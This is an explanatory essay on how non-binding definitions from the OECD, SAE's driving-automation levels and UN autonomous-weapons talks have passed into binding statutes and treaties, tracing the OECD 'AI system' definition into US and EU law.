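# How soft-law definitions enter binding AI law, and whether safety concepts such as loss of control can follow

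## What soft law is and how its definitions enter statutes

Soft law consists of rules, principles, standards and pledges that set expectations for how governments or companies should behave, but that no court can enforce as law. Binding law, or hard law, consists of the statutes, regulations and treaties that create enforceable duties. Legislators regulating artificial intelligence (AI) have taken many of their key terms from soft law, namely technical standards, pledges by AI companies, codes of the G7 group of large industrial democracies, and recommendations of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries. The best-known example is "AI system", whose OECD definition now appears, lightly altered, in the European Union (EU) AI Act. It is less clear whether terms from AI safety can also enter binding law. The main candidate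 is "loss of control", roughly a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

The OECD explains that its Council's decisions bind every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted them. Its recommendations are not binding, but they are a political commitment, and governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to follow them. The OECD's 2019 text on AI is a recommendation. So is the 2021 text on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, even though 193 countries signed up to it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) points out that both texts address governments, not companies. In contrast, an EU regulation such as the AI Act needs no national law to implement it, binds companies as well as states, and can be relied on directly by individuals in national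 courts.

Soft-law definitions aren't binding, so a government that finds the OECD's definition of AI too broad can ignore it. In a statute, a definition helps determine who has which legal duties. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019) distinguishes the scope clause ("this regulation applies to AI") from the legal definition that specifies what the clause covers ("AI means..."). A company whose product meets the definition may have to document, test or withdraw it, and a regulator may fine the company for failing to do so. If the product falls outside the definition, the company has no duties under that law, however dangerous the product may be.

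### Why governments choose soft law

Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes a camp of legal positivists for whom an instrument either binds or does not, so "soft law" is close to a contradiction in terms. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whose account Shaffer and Pollack adopt, instead consider whether the text creates a legal obligation, how precise it is, and whether it delegates authority to a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. Law is hard when all three are high, and it softens as any of them drops. On this view, a binding treaty full of vague phrases is partly soft. Shaffer and Pollack think each camp is right from its own perspective, since a judge has to decide whether a text binds, while negotiators can choose among degrees of hardness. For a definition in a statute, the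 judge's question matters most in the end. But precision matters a good deal during negotiation, because negotiators who know that a text will bind nobody have less reason to argue over every word.

Abbott and Snidal explain the choice between hard and soft law mostly by their trade-offs. Hard law makes promises credible because breaking them brings sanctions or a damaged reputation, so governments tend to choose it when cooperation would bring large gains and cheating would do real harm. But it takes long to negotiate, limits sovereignty and is difficult to change. Soft law is quicker to agree, limits sovereignty less and is easier to revise. It also copes better with uncertainty and disagreement, and bodies other than states can write it, including international secretariats, business associations and campaign groups. These advantages help explain why the first international texts on AI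 were soft law, since the technology was changing quickly and governments understood it unevenly. Abbott and Snidal regard soft law as sometimes a "way station" to hard law and often preferable in its own right.

Guzman and Meyer argue in *International Soft Law* (2010) that states also prefer soft law when they are unsure whether a rule will continue to suit them, because a soft rule is easier to abandon and therefore easier to update without a formal renegotiation. The OECD used this flexibility when it revised its AI recommendation in 2023 and 2024. A legislature that copies a definition from the recommendation into a statute loses this flexibility.

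Shaffer and Pollack mainly argue that governments also use soft law against hard law, promoting new non-binding texts to weaken binding ones they dislike. Not everyone who writes soft law, then, wants it to become binding. Their leading example is the long dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food, and they expect hard and soft law to conflict mainly where powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses. If they are right, an agreed set of terms for AI dangers could lead governments to promote rival terms as readily as to copy the agreed ones.

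### How outside wording gains legal force

In the simplest route, drafters copy the outside wording into a law's operative provisions, which create rights, duties or powers. The wording then becomes the legislature's own. The source need not be a policy document. Schuett finds that the five-part definition of AI in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 draws heavily on a university textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

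Drafters can also cite a text without reproducing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, a statute might give "AI system" the meaning it has in "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", an international standard on AI terminology. This is a static reference, so the 2022 edition still applies if the standards body publishes a new one. If the statute instead cited ISO/IEC 22989 "as amended from time to time", the reference would be dynamic, and each new edition would change the law without a vote in the legislature. A dynamic reference keeps the statute current, but it also lets an unelected committee change the scope of a legal duty.

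A presumption of conformity delegates less power to standards bodies. The legislature writes a requirement in general terms, and a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet it unless someone shows otherwise. Under the EU AI Act, a harmonised standard has this effect once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to show that they meet the requirement.

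Soft-law definitions can also enter binding law through treaties. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention's definition of an AI system nearly matches the OECD's, and a state that ratifies the convention accepts this definition along with the duties. Golpayegani and colleagues report that no signatory had ratified the convention as of March 2026, so it did not yet bind any state.

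Some wording affects how a law is interpreted without ever entering its operative provisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions that have a "legal" or "similarly significant" effect on a person. Schuett notes that the working definitions of those phrases come from guidance that the Article 29 Working Party, a group of data protection authorities, issued and the European Data Protection Board later endorsed. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, also guide interpretation. So do the committee reports of the US Congress, which courts routinely consult even though, as Guzman and Meyer observe, nobody considers them law. Their concept of soft law covers non-binding texts that shape how people understand binding ones.

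### Why the same wording spreads

Diffusion is political scientists' term for the spread of a rule from one government to others. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) defines it as a process in which earlier choices abroad systematically influence a government's decisions. Similar rules alone do not prove diffusion. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) discusses an objection that the statistician Francis Galton raised in 1889 to a comparison of marriage customs: tribes with the same custom might have taken it from a common source. Likewise, when two AI statutes share a definition, one legislature may have copied the other or both may have copied the OECD, and the texts may look the same either way.

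The literature offers four standard explanations. One is coercion, in which a powerful state or organisation makes adoption a condition of something else, as the EU does when it requires candidate countries to adopt its legislation before they join. Simmons and colleagues argue that to show coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they favoured the policy, and trace how they applied it. Some famous cases do not clearly meet this test. For example, Gilardi reports that several Latin American governments departed from the World Bank's advice on pensions even while they depended on outside money.

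Under competition, governments watch the countries they compete with for investment and exports. Gilardi finds no general evidence in the research of the feared race to the bottom, and in some fields finds the opposite. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers had to comply or lose the market. Exporters that have paid to meet stricter rules abroad gain an interest in having them at home. An AI developer that has already arranged its compliance around one large market's definition might well want other countries to adopt it too. According to Simmons and colleagues, evidence of competition would be adoption that follows the choices of a country's actual competitors, not just its general openness to trade.

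Learning means that governments use experience abroad, carefully or crudely, to estimate what a policy will do. Chile's privatisation of pensions in 1981 impressed much of Latin America, partly because savings had risen sharply, but it later became apparent that the rise had mostly other causes. Emulation means that governments adopt a policy because it has come to look like what a proper government does, and the consequences hardly matter. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) describes a school of thought that traces such norms to expert communities and international organisations, the same kinds of bodies that write AI definitions.

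These mechanisms can operate at the same time. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for all four, counting imitation of larger cities in place of emulation.

Definitions fit this scheme a little awkwardly. A legislature that copies a definition before any regulator or court has applied it has no track record from which to learn whether the definition works. It may still have learned that the wording was politically safe, which Gilardi also counts as learning. Otherwise, early copying seems more likely to reflect emulation or competition, and telling them apart requires drafting records or testimony from those involved.

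Gilardi also reports a finding by the political scientist Kurt Weyland that concrete models tend to spread with fewer changes than general principles, which leave each country to work out its own version. A finished definition is a very concrete model because a drafter can copy it into a bill. If Weyland's pattern holds for legal wording, many legislatures could endorse the principle that humans should stay in control of AI and still adopt different definitions.

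### What a statute demands of a definition

Wording that is easy to copy may still fail in court. Schuett derives six requirements for legal definitions, some from higher-ranking law and some from good drafting practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive, meaning that it must not cover cases the law has no reason to regulate. In the EU, this follows from the principle of proportionality, under which the Union may do no more than its aims require. A definition must also not be under-inclusive, or the law will miss cases it is meant to cover. It must be precise and understandable, so that people have fair notice of their duties. This requirement rests on the principle of legal certainty in Europe and on the vagueness doctrine in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1926 that a law violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".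 A definition should also be practicable, meaning that someone can establish each element from information that is normally available. It should be flexible enough to survive technical change.

Existing definitions of AI do badly on this list, in Schuett's assessment. They are too broad because they cover game-playing programs, which achieve goals in the world but need no regulation. Some are also too narrow. A definition that requires a system to achieve its goals excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, though that car is plainly dangerous. The definitions are vague, since many explain "intelligence" in terms of "goals", which are not much easier to define. Flexibility is the only requirement they clearly meet. The paper concedes that these assessments are Schuett's own judgement, and they rest on EU and US law alone, but the criticism about breadth is hard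 to dispute.

Schuett argues that "AI" is extremely vague, even compared with the many vague statutory terms that courts already handle, and that leaving it to the courts only changes who has to define it. The paper advises legislators to keep "AI" out of the scope clause and instead define what creates the risk, which may be the technical approach, the application or the capability, and preferably a combination of them. For instance, a law might cover facial recognition only in police work and only where the system learned from labelled examples. A revised version of the paper discusses the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021. It calls the proposal's definition of AI an "empty shell" because the real limits came from annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses. This partly supports broad definitions, since they do less harm when other provisions narrow the duties.

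Some safety concepts describe what a system can do, so they belong in Schuett's category of capabilities. Schuett rates this category well on precision, reasoning that a system often either has an ability or lacks it. That is plausible for the ability to move physical objects, but much less so for recursive self-improvement, the capability Schuett suggests for laws on very advanced AI. Schuett defines it as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", which arguably covers a music recommender that adjusts to its listeners.

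Changing a single word in a statute can change which systems it covers and who must comply. Suppose a clause read: "A developer must register any AI system that acts without human involvement." A spam filter deletes mail all day with nobody involved, so its developer would have to register it. A coding agent is a program that works on a software task for hours after a programmer starts it, and the programmer reads the results at the end. Its developer could argue that a human was involved at the start and the end. The clause would therefore cover a harmless product and miss the one the legislature probably had in mind. If "involvement" were changed to "approval", the agent would most likely be covered, because nobody approved its individual steps, although its developer might argue that the programmer approved the whole task at the start. The spam filter would still be covered. No other noun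 would exclude it, so the drafters would have to add another element, such as the ability to cause some specified harm. If "developer" were changed to "deployer", the duty would pass from the company that built the system to every business that uses it.

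## Earlier cases in privacy, driving automation and autonomous weapons

Lawmakers borrowed technical definitions from non-binding documents long before they began to regulate AI. The definition of "personal data" took decades to spread to much of the world. The levels of driving automation entered US law within a few years, but the UK declined to use them. Governments argued for more than a decade about what an autonomous weapon is. They agreed on a description in September 2026, but then failed to start negotiations on the treaty that many of them wanted it for.

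### Personal data

The OECD's Privacy Guidelines of September 1980 define personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual". An expert group led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby drafted them. European governments wanted to stop companies from evading national privacy laws by sending records abroad, while the United States suspected that those laws were partly meant to shut out American computer firms. The definition caused less disagreement, though the group had to decide whether it should also cover data about companies, as Austrian law did. The group limited it to data about people.

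In January 1981 the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty, Convention 108, with the same definition word for word. The OECD and the Council of Europe had drafted their texts in parallel and consulted each other, so the match doesn't show that a soft-law definition became binding within four months. Galton's objection applies here, since both organisations may have drawn on the same national laws. Germany's data protection act of 1977, for example, already covered details about an "identified or identifiable" natural person. The EU's 1995 directive on data protection changed only "individual" to "natural person" in the core phrase, and the General Data Protection Regulation kept that version. According to a recital, the directive builds on Convention 108, so the EU's definition comes most directly from the treaty.

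Australia's Privacy Act 1988 owes more to the OECD, whose recommendation its preamble cites. But its drafters wrote their own definition, which covers information "about an individual whose identity is apparent, or can reasonably be ascertained". New Zealand in 1993 and Canada in 2000 used "information about an identifiable individual". All three countries followed the OECD's principles but reworded its definition, which is some evidence against Weyland's finding that concrete models are adopted with fewer changes than principles.

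Replacing "relating to" with "about" probably weakened a journalist's case when he sought the data that the phone company Telstra held on his mobile phone use. An Australian tribunal decided in 2015 that some of the network data was about Telstra's service and not about him, and the Federal Court dismissed the privacy commissioner's appeal in 2017. Parliament had meanwhile moved closer to the OECD's wording by adopting the phrase "identified individual, or an individual who is reasonably identifiable", but it kept the word "about".

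Adoption was slow. Australia passed its law eight years after the Guidelines, did not extend it to private companies in general until December 2001, and even then exempted most small businesses. The EU's directive came fifteen years after the Guidelines, and the United States still has no general federal privacy law. By 2023, however, 162 countries had data privacy laws, according to a count by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf. The EU encouraged this by restricting transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave governments there a reason to legislate and exporters a reason to support them.

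Regulators and courts decide case by case whether a person is "identifiable", because no instrument can measure it. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of learning the user's identity from the internet provider. The same address might not be personal data for an operator without those means. Legislatures could accept this uncertainty because they had usually created an authority to resolve it. Those authorities have had many occasions to clarify the definition of personal data, because almost every duty in a privacy law depends on it, from keeping records secure to letting people see them.

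### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, published its standard J3016 in January 2014, which sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself under some conditions, and a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over under set conditions, such as a mapped city in good weather, and a Level 5 car has no such restrictions.

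The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, published its own five-level scheme in 2013 but replaced it with SAE's in voluntary guidance in September 2016. In June 2021 it issued a binding order requiring manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems and nearly all crashes involving systems at Levels 3 to 5. The legal duty to report therefore depended on definitions that SAE, a private association, had first published about seven years earlier.

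State legislatures used the standard in different ways. Nevada passed the country's first law on driverless cars in 2011, before J3016 existed, and defined them as cars that use "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive themselves. Nevada rewrote the law around SAE's levels in 2017. That same year, Texas copied much of SAE's definition of an automated driving system but added that the system must perform "any fallback maneuvers necessary to respond to a failure". A Level 3 system relies on a person for those maneuvers, so it meets SAE's definition but not Texas's.

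California's 2018 testing regulations cited the September 2016 edition of SAE's J3016 by date, which is a static reference. SAE published a new edition about two months after the regulations took effect. The mismatch did little harm because SAE kept the six levels of driving automation and mostly clarified the text around them. The 2021 edition added definitions of remote driving and of remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a car without driving it. A legislature that had copied SAE's wording in 2017 had to amend its statute to adopt any of these changes.

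SAE's committee acknowledges in J3016 that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level of driving automation, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. Companies therefore have some influence over which duties apply to them. Tesla, for instance, told California's regulator that its city-driving software was Level 2, which kept it outside the state's permit scheme for autonomous vehicles. The levels met little organised opposition in the United States, perhaps because car makers had helped to write them.

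The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use SAE's levels. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can in fact do so "safely and legally". Travelling autonomously means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Act largely follows a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The Commissions regarded SAE's levels as a useful vocabulary for engineers, but they needed a legal threshold at which the person in the driving seat stops being responsible for the driving. Once the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a company is responsible instead. Because passing the test can shift responsibility in this way, Parliament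 could hardly let the manufacturer's design intention alone decide whether a vehicle passes.

### Autonomous weapon systems

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons starts from a US Department of Defense definition. The department's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 covered any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", as FAS, a US science-policy organisation, reported at the time. The department removed the word "human" when it reissued the directive in January 2023, as Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, pointed out. The deletion changes little, because the glossary in the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an operator as a person.

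A weapon that meets the definition must be approved by three senior officials before formal development, and by three again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive governs only the department, which can rewrite it. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the department to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

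Inspecting a weapon does not always show whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose users never let it, arguably fits both descriptions. Just Security gives the example of the US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided on each attack. The directive also lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. If the formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives, and the drones hunt for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

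In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the UK joined the United States in proposing draft articles to the UN talks, based on the American idea of weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. Other definitions are much narrower, and a government using one could support a ban without giving up any weapon it has. British military doctrine of 2011 and 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon of the time could do. In 2018 China told the talks that the weapons in question would be impossible to stop once started and would learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

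The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013 and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (CCW GGE on LAWS). The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. In 2023 the members told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Governments could therefore work on a definition without deciding whether it would bind them.

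The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Paragraph 25 characterizes lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group preferred the word "characterization" to "definition". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the final wording, and the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) contains a draft from nine months earlier.

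| Text | What the system is | What it does | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2023 | "a weapon system" | can "select and engage targets" | "without further intervention by an operator" |
| CCW GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | can "identify, select, and engage a target" | no "intervention by a human operator" while the system does this |
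| Adopted report, September 2026, quoted by EJIL: Talk! | "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together" | is capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

The UN wording keeps the core of the US definition, which is selecting and engaging targets without intervention. Its phrase "specific group of targets" also has a parallel in the US directive. According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's Dutch chair explained shortly before adoption that the phrase means a grouping the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, rather than a category or class within which the system chooses. The US directive makes the same distinction between a specific group and a general class of targets, and it also gives a "particular formation"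 as an example. The resemblance is close enough to suggest borrowing, although the chair did not say who had proposed the phrase.

The chair also recorded that the characterization depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the system's purpose or primary function. Manufacturers therefore cannot avoid the characterization by pointing to what they intended, as they can under J3016. On the chair's reading, a drone built to destroy radar stations would be covered if it could choose its own targets and kill the crew.

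However, the focus on capability makes the text broad, and late changes to the wording may have made it broader. EJIL: Talk! argues that "functionally integrated" had excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The chair maintained that the replacement, "operating together", has the same meaning and avoids terms that delegations understood differently. But in a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, in combinations that nobody fixes in advance. Sensors that are not weapons could then count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review the legality of those sensors as they do for new weapons.

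Negotiators kept the characterization but dropped some of the proposed duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the version in the group's July draft a "workable and principled definition" and asked governments not to narrow it. It objected that the draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Negotiators had also removed a clause from earlier drafts that limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC still considered the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch took the same view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), after the group adopted its report. By then, according to Automated Decision Research, more than 70 states had taken a similar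 position on the group's work.

Turkey explained why a sceptical government could accept the text. Its delegate told the meeting that the elements create no new legal obligations, that the characterization is descriptive and leaves future understandings open, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

The CCW's members had to decide in November 2026 whether to take that step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over a five-day conference in Geneva. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and later simply an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". At about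 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, the conference agreed on a text that contained neither. It committed members to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attribute the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

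Just Security had cited disagreement over definitions as a leading reason for the slow progress of the talks. The events of 2026 suggest that this disagreement was partly about duties. Governments agreed on the wording when it imposed no obligations, but eleven weeks later two military powers refused to let it become the basis of a promised treaty. In privacy, other countries could legislate without the United States, whereas the CCW's consensus rule allowed the states with the most to lose to block everyone else. Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to seek them outside the convention, where they could reuse paragraph 25 without Russian or American consent.

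## How the OECD definition of an AI system reached US and EU law, 2018–2024

The OECD works by consensus, as the weapons talks in Geneva do, but its members agreed on a definition of an AI system in 2019. The definition was part of a recommendation that imposed no duties, and any government could then give the wording legal force on its own. The US Congress put a version into a bill the following year. The EU and the Council of Europe adopted a revised version in 2024, much of which had first appeared in the EU's own drafts.

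### The American definition of 2018

Congress had already defined AI once. Section 238 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, which became law in August 2018, told the Department of Defense to coordinate its AI work under a senior official. Subsection (g) lists five things that "artificial intelligence" includes, and a system needs to fit only one of them:

1. systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learn from data
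2. systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication
3. systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks
4. techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
5. systems designed to act rationally, such as robots that achieve goals by perceiving, planning and acting

Schuett traced this list to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality. The textbook's scheme reached the statute through two matching bills of December 2017, whose definition of AI the Congressional Research Service (2018) highlighted. The bills had separate entries for systems that think like humans, act like humans and act rationally, and gave the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person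 in conversation, as an example of acting like a human. Section 238(g) merged the first two entries and dropped the Turing test, but kept most of the rest.

Congress doesn't seem to have considered the result final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), section 238 also directed the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019, and the government still had no official definition.

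The list suited its original purpose. In *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), Cavello, Garcia and colleagues collected expert commentaries on the most influential legal definitions for Aspen Digital, a US policy programme. In his commentary on section 238(g), Mark Dalton points out that a broad definition let one official oversee very different military projects and supported budget requests for all of them. The same breadth would cause trouble in a law that imposed duties on companies. The list does not specify how much human oversight is "significant", and its fourth entry could cover a basic statistical model. Dalton also warns of "AI washing", the labelling of ordinary software as AI to get money or prestige.

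### The OECD's wording of 2019

The OECD began work on its own definition in 2018, through an expert group of more than 50 members that met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Officials from both governments that later copied the definition helped prepare it. The OECD's list of participants includes two European Commission officials and three US government officials, one of whom also worked on AI in the White House science office. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and DeepMind had staff in the group, as did trade unions and privacy campaigns.

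The group decided to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" itself because a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about, according to the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024). The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a machine-based system that can serve "a given set of human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real or virtual environments". It adds that AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The description doesn't use the word "intelligence". Trincado Castán's *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (2024) contrasts this with a definition that the European Commission's expert group was using at the time, which covered "systems that display intelligent behaviour" and so left open what intelligence is.

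This definition also draws heavily on Russell and Norvig's textbook, which treats AI as the study of agents, meaning anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, senses walls and dirt, works out where to go next, and moves. The OECD's expert group wrote a longer description along these lines, which the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* published in 2019 and openly based on the textbook's conceptual view of AI. It describes a system that takes inputs to perceive its environment, abstracts the perceptions into models, and uses the models to work out options. The recommendation kept only the beginning and end of the description, the objectives and the influence on environments. The American and OECD definitions both came partly from the same book, so some of their likeness is a case of Galton's problem.

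### The copy in US law

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 set up a programme to coordinate AI research across defence and civilian agencies. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2020, ten months after the OECD's recommendation, and it became law on 1 January 2021 as part of another defence authorisation act. The Act's definition of AI starts with an almost unchanged version of the OECD's wording about "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments".

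Its second sentence comes from the expert group's longer description. The group wrote that an AI system uses "machine and/or human-based inputs" to perceive environments, abstract the perceptions into models, and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". The Act lists the same three functions in the same order and keeps the last phrase word for word. Neither the longer description nor the Act has the comma that the recommendation places before "or decisions", a small further sign that the drafters worked from the longer description. Trincado Castán also identifies the expert group as the source and notes that the OECD left these functions out of its own definition.

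The drafters made a few small wording changes that affect what the definition covers. They replaced "and/or" with "and", so an AI system appears to need inputs from both machines and humans. The expert group had allowed for models built "in an automated manner" or "manually", but the Act mentions only the automated manner. Read literally, this excludes older expert systems such as MYCIN, a 1970s medical program whose developers wrote its rules from doctors' knowledge. The Act also omits the sentence about autonomy. These changes mattered little at the time because the Act mostly gave tasks to federal agencies, but other laws and orders have since relied on the definition.

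On 30 October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI adopted the definition by citing the Act, nine days before the OECD replaced the wording that Congress had copied. *International definitions of AI* records that a draft of the defence authorisation act for 2024 repeated the old definition in full. The phrase "human-defined objectives" is still in the U.S. Code (2024), the official compilation of federal statutes, and in a later copy that includes laws passed by the Congress of 2025 and 2026. In Cavello and colleagues' handbook, Nathan Walker counts six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump between 2023 and 2025 that use the 2020 definition. Walker wants Congress to bring the definition into line with the OECD's current text, but Walker's draft replacement keeps much of the Act's wording, including "human-defined objectives", which can be "direct or indirect".

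The delay illustrates the drawback of copying that Guzman and Meyer's account of soft law would predict. The OECD adopted its revision about three weeks after committee approval, while Congress left its copy unchanged for years. It is less clear how much that copy leaves out. The old wording doesn't mention generated content, but Walker argues that it probably covers generative AI, since a language model produces text by predicting it. The phrase "human-defined objectives" could be a bigger problem, because it might exclude AI agents that set their own goals. However, the Act's test is whether a system *can* make predictions or decisions for objectives that humans define, and nearly every agent can, even if it sometimes pursues other objectives. A court could reasonably treat such an agent as AI under either version, though a company would have more room to dispute this under the older one.

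Section 238(g) also remains in use. A 2022 federal law on government use of AI refers to it, as does a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, though Walker regards the memorandum's reference as a mistake. The US government therefore has two general definitions of AI in force, and a hand-built expert system could count as AI under Section 238(g) but not under the other definition.

This is common enough that Cavello and colleagues organise their whole handbook by descent. They find that existing and proposed laws that define AI almost always take their wording from one of four families:

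| Family | Origin | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Section 238(g), 2018 | Human-like or rational abilities, in a list |
| AI system | OECD recommendation, 2019 | Outputs that influence an environment |
| Automated decision system | US Algorithmic Accountability Act, proposed in 2019 | Effects of a decision on people, whatever the technology |
| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act, 2024 | Models that can serve many uses |

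Laws often combine more than one family, and the handbook concentrates on texts that matter to American legislators. But its account of how the copying happens draws on interviews with legislative staff and drafters. They described reusing definitions whole or with light changes, often for laws with quite different aims, and with little knowledge of the assumptions behind the original. Drafters who work this way could easily lose a companion term that limited the original definition. The handbook's introduction argues that such mistakes have become more serious in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision weakened agencies' power to interpret unclear terms in the laws they enforce.

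### Three drafts in Brussels

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, took the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" from the OECD definition and reused its list of predictions, recommendations and decisions. It added "content" to that list of outputs, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. It also limited AI to software developed with techniques listed in an annex, which the Commission could update without a new vote on the Act. The annex kept some of the flexibility that definitions usually lose when they are copied into law.

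The annex had three parts. The first covered machine learning, and the second covered approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, such as expert systems. The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. It caused most of the trouble because almost any program uses some of these. Business groups and companies such as IBM and Intel complained that the definition was too broad, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and some others thought it too narrow. Trincado Castán describes two sides in the debate. One wanted to regulate harmful uses whatever the software, and some of its members suggested calling the law a "Software Act". The other wanted to cover only the techniques that create new risks, such as machine-learning models whose workings nobody can explain. Both sides could see that a list of techniques also lets developers avoid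 the law by switching to a technique that isn't listed.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, tried to narrow the definition. In November 2021 its Slovenian presidency circulated a draft that defined an AI system as one that receives "machine and/or human-based data and inputs" and "infers how to achieve" its objectives. The first phrase closely follows the OECD expert group's longer description, which also includes the idea of inference. The Council's position of late 2022 kept inference but dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives. It deleted the annex but wrote machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition itself. The disputed statistical methods mostly reappeared in two new recitals. Under another recital, a system that uses only human-written rules to carry out operations automatically should not count as AI.

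The European Parliament moved the other way. In 2022, its legal affairs committee considered a draft opinion that would have limited the law largely to machine learning. But by early March 2023, the lead negotiators had stopped defining AI by technique. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* quotes their text, which covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that can generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". Parliament adopted this wording in June. In its version of the recital, it called for a definition "aligned with the work of international organisations working on artificial intelligence", to ensure legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance.

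None of these reasons includes evidence that the OECD's definition worked in practice. They fit emulation better than learning. They may also fit competition, since Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* reports that several political groups and industry bodies had asked for the alignment. A company that sells AI in many countries saves money if one definition applies in all of them.

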